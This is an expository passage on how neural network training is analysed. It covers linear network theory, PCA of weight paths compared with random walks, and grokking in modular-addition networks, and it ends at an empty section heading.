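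Rumelhart's full model also needs nonlinear units. The correct output for "canary" depends on whether the relation is "can" or "has", but a linear network can only add a fixed contribution from the relation to a fixed contribution from the item. Saxe and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the relations, and they list context-dependent computation among the things their theory does not cover.

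*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) compares linear and nonlinear networks by their predictions instead of their weights or hidden activations. It builds on experiments with image classifiers that had between 0.6 million and 50 million weights. Each checkpoint is a point whose position depends on the probabilities the network assigns to all the images. Two dimensions captured 71 per cent of the structure in the distances between these points, and 50 dimensions captured 98 per cent.

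Mao and colleagues found that linear models trained on the same images follow similar paths. A map built from the linear models alone could represent the nonlinear networks well. The two still differed clearly, and only the nonlinear networks fitted the training images perfectly.

This is evidence that linear theory is informative about large networks, but it does not confirm Saxe and colleagues' equation. The models that Mao and colleagues analyse mathematically have no hidden layer, so their learning does not follow S-curves. Their errors shrink at different speeds because of correlations among the *inputs*, which Saxe and colleagues assume are absent. In the images, text and sounds that Mao and colleagues measured, these correlations varied very widely in strength. With such data, the order of learning could reflect the structure of the inputs as well as their link to the outputs.

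In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that a common method of learning word vectors in effect splits a table of word co-occurrences into two smaller matrices, much as the linear network does with its table of items and properties. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) cites both this result and the theory of Saxe and colleagues. According to its title, hierarchy in language models comes from co-occurrence. That would explain the hierarchy's origin, but researchers would have to examine a language model at successive checkpoints to find out whether it learns the hierarchy from the top down.

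### Individual weights remain undetermined

The equations determine the product W²W¹ at every moment, but not the two matrices separately. Multiplying W¹ by any invertible matrix Q and W² by Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. Q can reorder the hidden units or, because the network is linear, mix them. The animal-plant distinction might therefore be represented by a single hidden unit in one run and spread over all 16 in another.

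Small starting weights restrict Q almost entirely to rotations, which preserve the distances between hidden patterns. To show this, Saxe and colleagues trained two networks with small starting weights, which developed different hidden units but nearly identical similarities between items. Another pair with large starting weights learned the same outputs, but even these similarities differed.

This qualifies the earlier finding that NETtalk's cluster trees agreed across runs. Such agreement may depend on how training began as well as on the task. Theiss and colleagues found that redundant units can also change the similarities in nonlinear networks.

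An analyst can avoid the ambiguity by applying SVD to the product of the trained matrices instead of to each matrix. Saxe and colleagues did this with a noisy table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features that had no visible structure. The SVD revealed three strong modes, and sorting the items and features by them exposed three hidden categories.

They also derived when such a category is learnable. For a category of Kₒ items and K_f features in a table of Nₒ items and N_f features, the condition is

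SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how much more often the category's features occur in its own items than elsewhere. With an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features scores 1.26 in the table above, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 features scores only 0.71, so the network can't distinguish it from the noise.

### Whether to explain the weights or the learning

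Saxe and colleagues explain the network without inspecting its trained weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that neural networks in general should be explained this way. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights, and even someone who has them all cannot explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

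Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on how far the knowledge needed for a task can be compressed. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games, but no one has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. They think recognising objects is more like Go because the world is full of arbitrary details. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them. No one could work this out from a general principle, so a network has to store it. They report that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, do not readily compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people cannot understand even the compressed versions.

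They consider the architecture, the loss and the learning rule to be the compact part. These also let researchers predict the effects of changes and build networks for other tasks, whereas a finished set of weights is of little use beyond its own task. They extend the argument to brains, suggesting that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works.

One reply is that temperature and pressure summarise a gas well, even though it has far too many atoms to describe individually. Lillicrap and Kording answer that atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They suggest looking for a proof that a trained network is beyond understanding, but don't claim to have one. They say it would count against their view if there were an intermediate language in which someone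 could write a powerful network directly, without training it.

The semantic network supports much of this view. Its S-curve follows from training two layers of weights by gradient descent on squared error, and the theory predicts what happens when one layer is removed. Inspecting the balance-scale network's connections had revealed a similar curve but could not have produced the equation.

The network separates animals from plants first because of the strengths of the modes, which come from the data and are not implied by the architecture, loss or learning rule. Lillicrap and Kording count data among the things no one can describe compactly, but here four strengths and their patterns describe the data completely. With those, a person could write down working weights for the four-item network without training it. The same is true of the symmetry detector, given its 1:2:4 ratio. Both networks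 are tiny, so they show only that an intermediate description is possible when the task has a simple structure. Natural images might have a partial summary of this kind, with broad regularities in a few strong modes and details such as facts about balloons in a long tail of weak ones.

Learning rules also leave differences between runs unexplained. Some of the symmetry and counting networks succeeded and others failed with the same architecture, loss and learning rule. An analyst has to look at the weights or activations of a particular run to find out what went wrong. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate the training histories of language models, which they cannot do with brains. But it describes the study of these models' mechanisms as "pre-paradigmatic", with many interesting results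 and little agreement on a framework.

In a linear network, an analyst can use each of the two approaches to check the other. A mode's strength at any checkpoint is uᵀW²W¹v, where v is the mode's pattern over items and u is its pattern over properties, and the analyst can compare this number with the predicted curve. If a mode rises earlier than predicted, comparing c₁ with c₂ at the first checkpoint will show whether an unbalanced start is the reason.

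## Principal components of the whole weight path

Saxe and colleagues could calculate in advance how a linear network's weights would change. For most networks nobody can do this, but an analyst can record the weights during training and summarise their path with PCA.

The analyst saves all the weights at T checkpoints, subtracts each weight's mean across them and finds the components, as in the four-checkpoint example in the first section. A plot of the first two components shows the path as a curve, and their share of the variance measures how much of the movement the plot captures. For a network with 819,557 weights, the covariance matrix would have about 670 billion entries. The analyst can instead use the T × T table of dot products between the centred checkpoints, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues and only 40,000 entries for 200 checkpoints.

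Gallagher proposed the method in *Multi-layer Perceptron Error Surfaces* (2000) and noted that it also indicates how much individual weights matter to training. In *Visualization of learning in multilayer perceptron networks using principal component analysis* (2003), Gallagher and Downs found it effective for backpropagation and many other learning algorithms. Lorch applied it to deep networks in *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA* (2016).

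Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained a network with 819,557 weights on the MNIST handwritten digits and saved the weights after each of 200 epochs. Two principal components accounted for 81.39 per cent of the variance, and ten for 95.63 per cent. The plotted path was smooth and strongly curved. Lipton concluded that training takes a route that is far from straight, and speculated that the path's smoothness and small number of dimensions might help predict where the weights would go next.

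*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), by Hao Li and colleagues, drew such paths over contours of the loss for an image classifier. Early in training, the paths tended to cross the contours at right angles, as they would if the network were moving straight downhill. Two directions accounted for 40 to 90 per cent of the variation, and Li and colleagues concluded that the paths were very low-dimensional.

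### Why a random walk gives the same picture

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that these observations can arise without learning. In a random walk, every step is an independent random change that averages zero. They proved that a long, high-dimensional random walk also has most of its variance in a few components and a smooth curve as its plot.

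A walk with three steps, each at right angles to the others, shows how this happens.

| Checkpoint | Position | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Although the walk never repeats a direction, the first component accounts for 68 per cent of the variance, the second for 20 and the third for 12. Each position is the sum of the steps before it, so the first and last checkpoints are three steps apart while neighbouring ones are one step apart. The first component therefore separates early checkpoints from late ones. The second separates the ends from the middle, which gives the plot its U shape.

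In a space of many dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles to one another without anyone arranging it, because the positive and negative products of their coordinates nearly cancel out. All long walks with the same number of steps therefore have nearly the same table of dot products, apart from an overall scale. The eigenvectors of this table are cosine waves over time. The first component completes half a cycle during the walk, the second a full cycle, and the third one and a half. For n steps, the eigenvalue of component k is

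λₖ = 1/(2(1 − cos(πk/n))) ≈ n²/(π²k²).

Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because more steps add up before the wave reverses direction. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k's share of the variance approaches 6/(π²k²). This gives 60.8 per cent for the first component, 15.2 for the second and 6.8 for the third.

Plotting one cosine wave against another produces a Lissajous curve. Components 1 and 2 form a parabola, and components 1 and 3 form an S. The walk is jagged, but the plot is smooth because the leading components include only the walk's slowest changes. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots matched the predicted curves closely. The result holds even when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. For very long walks, momentum does not change the share of variance each component explains.

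Lipton's figures are close to those for a random walk.

| | First two components | First ten components |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton's network | 81.4% | 95.6% |
| Long random walk | 76.0% | 94.2% |

A curved plot is therefore not evidence that the loss landscape forces training to turn. A smooth plot also does not show that the path was predictable, because the components are computed from the complete path, including its end. A random walk's next step is unpredictable however smooth the plot looks afterwards.

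Lipton also found that networks that started from the same weights but processed the examples in different orders ended up about equally far from one another. This has a similar explanation. Independent movements of equal length in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so their end points are all about √2 times that length apart. Lipton instead took the equal distances to suggest a strong symmetry in weight space.

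### Whether to subtract the mean

The random-walk shares depend on how the analyst prepares the data. Li and colleagues subtracted the final weights from each checkpoint, which makes no difference if the PCA program then subtracts the mean, as most do. If it doesn't, the share of component k in a random walk becomes 8/(π²(2k − 1)²), or 81 per cent for the first component and 9 per cent for the second. Their total, 90 per cent, is the top of the range Li and colleagues reported. The path with the lowest reported figure, 40 per cent, was less concentrated than a random walk under either method.

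*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026), which studies a transformer, the type of network used for most language models, recommends not subtracting the mean. It argues that subtracting the mean removes steady drift and spreads it over all the components. This seems wrong for drift in a straight line, which stays straight after centring and fits into one component. Leaving the mean in does increase the first component's share, but it does so for random walks as well. In the first section's example, with four checkpoints and two weights, measuring from the starting weights would increase that share from 83 to 92 per cent.

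### Real training runs against the random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also compared random walks with the weight paths of two trained models. The first model was a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. At first, its path was more directed than a random walk. By the middle of training, the variance was spread more evenly over all the components except the first.

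A random walk in a valley behaves this way. Suppose each step includes a pull that removes a fraction α of the distance to the bottom. A walk that starts at the bottom first spreads out freely, until the pull balances the noise at a distance of about 1/√(α(2 − α)) times the average step length. With α = 0.01, this distance is about seven step lengths, and the pull starts to have a noticeable effect after about 50 steps. In a space of many dimensions, the walk then wanders at roughly that distance and practically never returns to the bottom.

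The second model was ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, which they trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. They recorded every step in three stretches of 1,500, at the beginning, middle and end of training. To make the calculation feasible, they projected the weights onto 30,000 random dimensions before running the PCA. The components' shares of the variance mostly matched those of a random walk, but the first component's share was larger than expected, especially near the end of training. Plots from the middle of training looked almost like a random walk's parabola, with the ends turned slightly outward.

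The plots mainly show features that training shares with a random walk, but the network did not learn by wandering at random, since a random walk would not have reached 71 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The excess in the first component is itself a difference between training and a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein attribute it to drift, meaning that the network kept moving in a consistent direction over long stretches. *GradVis* (2019), which describes software for visualising training, therefore goes too far in reading the result as a claim that such plots contain no useful information.

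### How little drift is enough

Even weak drift can have a large effect on the first component. Suppose each step combines a random change of length 1 with a steady push of 0.1 in one direction. The random changes partly cancel, so the distance they cover grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while the push covers a distance proportional to the number of steps. The first component's share of the variance therefore rises with the length of the recording, even though the steps stay the same.

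| Steps recorded | Share of the first component |
|---|---|
| 50 | 68% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

A high share of the variance thus does not show that most of each update goes in one direction. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), for example, reports that the first two components explain more than 90 per cent of the variance in the weight paths of small networks that learn to solve equations from physics. The loss was bowl-shaped in the plane of these components, and the paper suggests that training may never reach the more irregular parts of the landscape. But weak drift could produce the same share, and the plane leaves out the directions in which the weights moved less.

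*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) compares weight paths during grokking with random walks. In grokking, a network begins to generalise long after it has learned its training examples. The first principal component of the path of the attention weights, which control how the network combines information from different positions, accounted for 68 to 83 per cent of the variance. This was 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random-walk baseline.

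The comparison rules out a simple random walk, but the number of standard deviations exaggerates the difference. The shares hardly vary between random walks with many dimensions, so even a small excess is many standard deviations. The lowest share, 68 per cent, is only seven percentage points above the limit for a long random walk.

A good baseline should also have the same step sizes as the training run, because steps often shrink during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein measured this shrinkage in a linear model trained on artificial data, then generated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. The PCA plots of the two paths looked very similar. An analyst could build such a baseline for any run by keeping the length of each recorded step and randomising its direction, then repeating the PCA. Any remaining differences would come from the directions of the steps.

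### Drift after the network has learned the task

The evidence for drift is clearest late in training. In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, Feng and Tu (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST and analysed the 2,500 weights between those layers. They used stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each weight change from a small random batch of examples, and recorded the weights' path for ten epochs after the loss had stopped falling quickly. The weights moved steadily along the first component for much longer than an epoch. They followed a random walk along all the other components, where their velocity became unrelated to its earlier value in less than an epoch.

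Feng and Tu tested the effect of the drift by moving the trained weights along the first component and measuring the loss. The movement mainly widened the gap between the output for the correct digit and those for the wrong ones. Their loss was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which can keep falling after the answer is right. For instance, raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the loss from 0.010 to 0.001 without changing the classification. The weights therefore keep moving, but more slowly as the loss shrinks. This may also be why the weights in Lipton's networks kept moving long after the error reached zero at around epoch 100.

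Feng and Tu also reported that about 35 components accounted for 90 per cent of the variance left after excluding the drift. They took this as a sign of low-dimensional dynamics, but the same number of components would account for about 96 per cent in a long random walk. Their better evidence is that, between components 20 and 200, the shares of variance fell faster than they would in a random walk.

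In the master's thesis *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, Haink (2023) found similar drift in the 8,192 weights between two hidden layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Movement along the first component was almost perfectly linear at first, but not after about 500 epochs. Haink explains this with a model in which the network approaches the bottom of a very shallow valley, covering a fixed fraction of the remaining distance in each epoch. If that fraction were 0.1 per cent, the movement would slow by only 1 per cent over ten epochs and so look linear, but it would slow by 39 per cent over 500.

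Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, changed the direction of the drift. The position along the first component moved towards zero with decay and away from zero without it. Haink tested the components by rebuilding the layer from them one at a time. The first component alone restored much of the network's accuracy when training had no decay, but reaching full accuracy took about 500 components when it did.

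The undecayed network's drift pointed largely in the same direction as its weights, with a cosine of about 0.7, because training was still enlarging them. Rebuilding the layer from the first component therefore restored much of the finished weights, including patterns learned long before the recording began. The result does not mean that the network stored its knowledge in one dimension of movement.

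### Whether large components matter to the loss

The random-walk theory suggests that the components with the most variance are the least important for the network's answers. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the weights drift farther in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in those where it rises steeply. After enough steps, the leading components are therefore the directions in which movement affects the loss least.

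Feng and Tu found more variance in steeper directions. If F is the width of the valley along a component, the variance was roughly proportional to 1/F⁴, so a valley twice as wide had about a sixteenth of the variance. They attribute this to noise from differences between batches, which pushes the weights harder where the loss is steep. Their theory gave a relation closer to 1/F², so it explains why the variance falls as the valley widens, but not why it falls so fast.

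Haink cites later work that found a short recording can distort the relation. In that work, variance increases with steepness only up to a point and then stays constant. The ranking of the components therefore depends on the noise and the length of the recording as well as on the landscape. Moving the weights along a direction and measuring the loss, as Feng and Tu did, is a more reliable test of whether that direction matters.

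### Principal components of a single layer

PCA can also describe one layer's weight matrix at a single checkpoint. The calculation is similar, but the points are different.

| | PCA of the weight path | PCA of one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Each point | all the recorded weights at one checkpoint | the incoming weights of one unit |
| Checkpoints needed | many | one |
| Leading component | a direction in which the network moved | a pattern over the layer's inputs that its units weight strongly |
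| Baseline | random walk | matrix of random weights |

A layer's baseline also contains apparent structure. If a large layer has as many units as inputs and its weights are random with variance 1, the eigenvalues range from about 0 to 4 instead of all being 1. Only eigenvalues well above this range indicate that the layer has learned something.

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) found that trained layers had a few large eigenvalues, followed by a tail like that of a random matrix. In a layer of width 128, keeping only about the first 30 components of the weights did not reduce the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks in this experiment had fixed filters for spatial patterns and learned only how to combine the filters' outputs.

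In these networks, training mainly amplified certain components of the starting weights and left the rest nearly unchanged. For example, suppose two units start with incoming weights of (0.3, −0.2) and (−0.4, 0.1), and training multiplies the part along the direction (1, 1) by ten. The weights become (0.75, 0.25) and (−1.75, −1.25). Both units now respond mostly to the sum of their inputs, but with different strengths and signs, which come from their random starting weights. The difference between each unit's two weights is still 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second.

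This may explain why Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match NETtalk's hidden units between runs. If each unit is an amplified random sample, two runs need to have the same overall distribution of weights, but not units with matching roles. Guth and colleagues therefore aligned their networks by rotating one layer's activations as a whole to fit another's, instead of pairing individual units. After this alignment, separately trained networks had the same leading components. Networks with weights drawn at random from the estimated distribution were about as accurate as trained ones if they were wide enough.

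This account may not apply to all networks. The new weights were drawn from a normal distribution, an assumption that Guth and colleagues consider too strong for harder tasks at ordinary widths. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the tail of random weights almost disappeared, which suggests that training changed more than a few components.

Haink compared a layer's singular patterns with the components of its path over ten epochs at the end of training. Without weight decay, the path's first component overlapped most with the layer's strongest patterns. With decay, it overlapped mainly with the random tail, probably because the decay was still shrinking leftover random weights. In that case, the largest movement late in training is a poor indicator of what the layer has learned.

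### Hundreds of models trained on different periods

The points in a PCA can also be separately trained networks. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, used this approach to test whether weights reflect changes in the training data over time. He divided a collection of Reddit posts from 2013 to 2018 into 35 periods and trained ten classifiers on each, with different seeds, to identify different kinds of misinformation. He did the same for 56 periods of Yelp reviews, training the classifiers to predict star ratings. This gave 350 Reddit networks with about 2.9 million weights each and 560 Yelp networks with about 198,000 each, all with one hidden layer.

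In a plot of the first two components, the networks initially grouped by seed, which Guan attributes to permutation symmetry. Networks with the same seed presumably started from the same random weights, so the same hidden units tended to take on similar roles.

Guan then aligned the hidden units with a method based on the work of Ainsworth and colleagues. For each unit, he listed its incoming and outgoing weights. Within each period, he reordered every network's units to give the best total match with an average network, and repeated this as the average changed. Although this changed only the order of the hidden units, it produced a different picture, in which networks from the same period formed groups and the groups followed one another in a path through time.

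Guan retained three components, which together accounted for 11.47 per cent of the variance for Reddit and 11.10 per cent for Yelp, so the plots omit most of the differences between the networks. The components still capture much more variance than chance would produce. With 350 unrelated networks of this size, each component would account for about 0.3 per cent, whereas the first component here accounts for 7.35 per cent.

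These shares are not comparable with the 80 or 90 per cent common for a single run, where each checkpoint contains all the changes before it. Each of Guan's networks was trained from scratch, so accumulated training steps cannot explain the path through time. Gradual changes in the data could explain it, even if they had no consistent direction.

Guan also used the aligned weights to divide each timeline into phases. On a score that counts all categories equally, networks did better on other periods in their own phase than on other phases, by 0.109 for Reddit and 0.018 for Yelp. But dividing the timelines into blocks of equal length gave nearly the same advantages, 0.104 and 0.017. The alignment also removed only differences in the order of hidden units, not those from rescaling ReLU units. Guan suggests this may be one reason distances between the weights predicted performance on other phases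 less well than differences in how common each category was. The rank correlations for Reddit were −0.62 and −0.88, respectively.

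## A modular-addition network whose weights change before its behaviour does

A PCA of the weight path shows how a network's weights changed during training, but not how those changes affected its answers. For networks that learn modular addition, researchers have worked out what the final weights compute and then looked for that computation at earlier checkpoints.

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. The same rule works for a clock of any size. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 = 7.

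### Learning the examples first and the rule much later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of such operations. They gave each network some of the entries and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 3 comes after 2.

In one run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the unseen entries hardly improved for about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near one million steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

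The delay depends on the amount of data. When the networks trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table for combining permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With large training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose nearly together. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y, the networks did not generalise in the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table.

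Power and colleagues also made two-dimensional plots of the output weights. For some networks trained on modular addition, the numbers lay on a circle, with each number next to the one 8 higher. This was a clue to how the weights solve the task.

### Five frequencies in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method in detail for addition modulo 113. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network by the computations inside it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count Elman's PCA of hidden states as part of the field's history.

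The network was a transformer, which processes a sequence of symbols. Its input had the form "a b =". An embedding matrix turned each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer then moved information between positions, in amounts that depended on the symbols there, and a layer of 512 hidden ReLU units processed the result. At the equals sign, the network gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, and its answer was the one with the highest score.

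Nanda and colleagues trained the network on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30 per cent) for 40,000 epochs, updating its weights once per epoch. It soon fitted the training pairs but began to answer the others correctly only at around epoch 10,000.

Each row of the embedding matrix has 113 weights, one for each number. A Fourier transform rewrites the row as a sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles across it. For example, the weights 2, 1, 0, 1 for the numbers 0 to 3 are a constant 1 plus a cosine wave with values 1, 0, −1, 0. Like SVD, the transform splits a table of weights into simple parts, but it uses the same waves for every network.

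A list of 113 weights can contain 56 frequencies, and random weights would contain some of each. In the trained embedding matrix, only six frequencies had a noticeable size, and the rest of the network used five of them, those with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles. Nanda and colleagues then multiplied together the weight matrices between the hidden units and the scores. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this product with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of its size.

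These two results come from the weights alone, but the hidden activations agreed well with them. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with just one of the five frequencies explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in the unit's activation across inputs.

### How waves can add two numbers

The cosine and sine of an angle give a position on a circle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is at A = 300° and 3 is at B = 90°.

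| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300° | 0.5 | −0.866 |
| 3 | 90° | 0 | 1 |

Two trigonometric identities give the position of the sum:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5×0 − (−0.866)×1 = 0.866

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.866×0 + 0.5×1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1 o'clock. The wrapping needs no extra step, because 390° and 30° are the same place on the circle.

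A third identity scores every possible answer c, whose angle is C:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

The answer 1 gets 0.866×0.866 + 0.5×0.5 = 1, the answer 2 gets 0.866, and the answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1. For each answer, cos C and sin C are fixed numbers, so the output weights can store them and this step is an ordinary weighted sum. The first two identities are harder for a network because they multiply values that both depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention layer and the hidden units did this multiplication together.

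With only one frequency, the right answer would barely beat the best wrong one, scoring 1 against 0.998 on a 113-hour clock. Several frequencies widen the gap because they all peak at the right answer but give their next-highest scores to different wrong answers. If the five frequencies in this network counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one, 16 hours away, would score 2.6.

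Nanda and colleagues tested whether the hidden layer computed the sum by projecting its activations onto the ten directions in the output weights, much as Bullinaria had done with the reading network. Along each direction, a single wave in a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance.

### What happened when parts were removed

Unlike Elman, Nanda and colleagues tested their interpretation by changing the network and measuring the effect.

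| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 hidden activations with their one-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten output directions in the hidden activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions this network did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

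The removals are stronger evidence than the improvements. At a loss of 0.00000024, the network already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9999998, so reducing the loss further makes no practical difference. The improvements do show, however, that the remaining frequencies contributed nothing useful.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier points in training and calculated two new measures from the network's scores.

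They calculated restricted loss by keeping only the waves in a + b at the five frequencies, plus a constant, and measuring the loss of what remained. A low value means the network can already add by this method, even if other parts of it spoil the answers. They calculated excluded loss by removing the five frequencies, keeping everything else and measuring the loss on the training pairs. A low value means the network can produce those answers in some other way, presumably from memory. This assumes that memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, so losing five makes little difference.

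| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | still high | falls suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | begins to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose, which showed that the training answers depended more and more on the five frequencies. From its answers alone, the network seemed to have memorised its examples and stopped improving. The balance-scale network at epoch 40 also changed internally before its behaviour changed.

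The network can have a partly working method and still give wrong answers. Suppose that for some unseen pair the waves put the right answer ahead by 2, but leftovers from memorising add 5 to one of the wrong answers. The network gives that wrong answer until the leftovers shrink below 2, then switches to the right one. If many pairs switch at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though the weights change gradually.

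Neither measure could have been used to forecast the change, because both depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified in the finished network. They also measured how unevenly the weights were spread over all the frequencies, which can be done without knowing the important ones in advance. But this measure rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already falling. They acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a change will come.

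### Why weight decay matters

In Nanda and colleagues' setup, weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent per epoch. Over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, this would reduce a weight to about 0.03 per cent of its starting size unless the loss gradient counteracted the decay.

After memorisation, the training loss is close to zero and has little effect on the weights, so weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights. Memorising requires the network to store about 3,800 separate answers, whereas the general solution uses the same five frequencies for every pair. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell more steeply during cleanup, as this explanation predicts. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and it did not happen without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a method that discourages overfitting).

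However, Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run on division. They trained their network 25 times as long as Nanda and colleagues trained theirs, and other influences may have helped it generalise. In their other experiments, noise from small random batches also helped networks generalise. Weight decay therefore seems to be an effective cause of grokking but not the only possible one. In the experiments on permutations, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most alternatives.

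*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gives a more general explanation based on the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, the training loss is typically L-shaped and the test loss U-shaped, so a network with large weights can fit its training examples and still do badly on others. It generalises only after its weights shrink to the bottom of the U, which takes a long time if weight decay is weak. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

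### How far the three phases hold elsewhere

Nanda and colleagues report similar results with other seeds, primes and deeper transformers, and on several other algorithmic tasks. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell together.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also found three stages, but different ones. Their network had one layer of 512 ReLU units and no attention layer, and learned addition modulo 23 from 75 per cent of the pairs. During memorisation, its frequencies were already growing, although mixed with one another, and the only unseen pairs it got right were training pairs in reverse order, such as 5 + 3 when it had trained on 3 + 5. In the second stage, the test loss dropped sharply while the weights were still growing. Weight decay became the main influence only after about step 10,000,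 when it slowly corrected the remaining errors.

In the transformer, by contrast, the weights were already shrinking during circuit formation, and the test loss did not fall until cleanup. Both studies support a slow shift from memorised answers to a few clean waves. They differ on when generalisation begins and what drives it, so the epochs and phases may not hold for other networks.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) goes further and questions whether training forms the method after memorisation at all. It examined ReLU networks trained on data with so many wrong labels that they could not generalise and reached only 0.40 per cent accuracy. Their input weights still contained waves whose phases (how far each wave is shifted) largely matched the relation needed for addition. Idealised networks built from these phases reached 95.8 per cent accuracy. The paper concludes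 that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there.

Some of that accuracy comes from the reconstruction, which replaces the messy trained weights with clean waves. Applying the same procedure to untrained networks would show how much the phases contribute. Even so, the result suggests that a high restricted loss does not prove a network has learned nothing useful, since noisy weights can hide a partly correct method.

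Grokking can also occur without such a circuit. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that some researchers suspected it was unique to transformers until others found it in simpler networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, then produced it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without layers of units. A delayed jump in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a model has gone through memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Researchers have also looked for stages in language models, where the tasks are much less well defined.

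### Why different runs use different frequencies

He and colleagues explain how each hidden unit comes to specialise in one frequency. A unit starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. If the starting weights are small, each frequency grows independently of the others, like the modes in Saxe and colleagues' linear network. A frequency grows fastest if it starts strong and the unit's input and output waves are nearly aligned. Growth speeds up as the wave gets stronger, so a small early lead widens until one frequency dominates the unit.

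Unlike in the linear network, the data give no frequency an advantage. On a clock with a prime number of hours, renumbering the hours can turn any frequency into any other, so which frequencies the network learns depends on its random starting weights.

Different seeds can therefore produce networks that give the same answers but have quite different scores. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that differed only in their starting weights learned addition modulo 31 from the same data, and their scores correlated at 0.446. As a control for claims about key frequencies, the paper also compares keeping or removing the strongest frequencies in the first-layer weights with keeping or removing random ones.

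### The clock and the pizza

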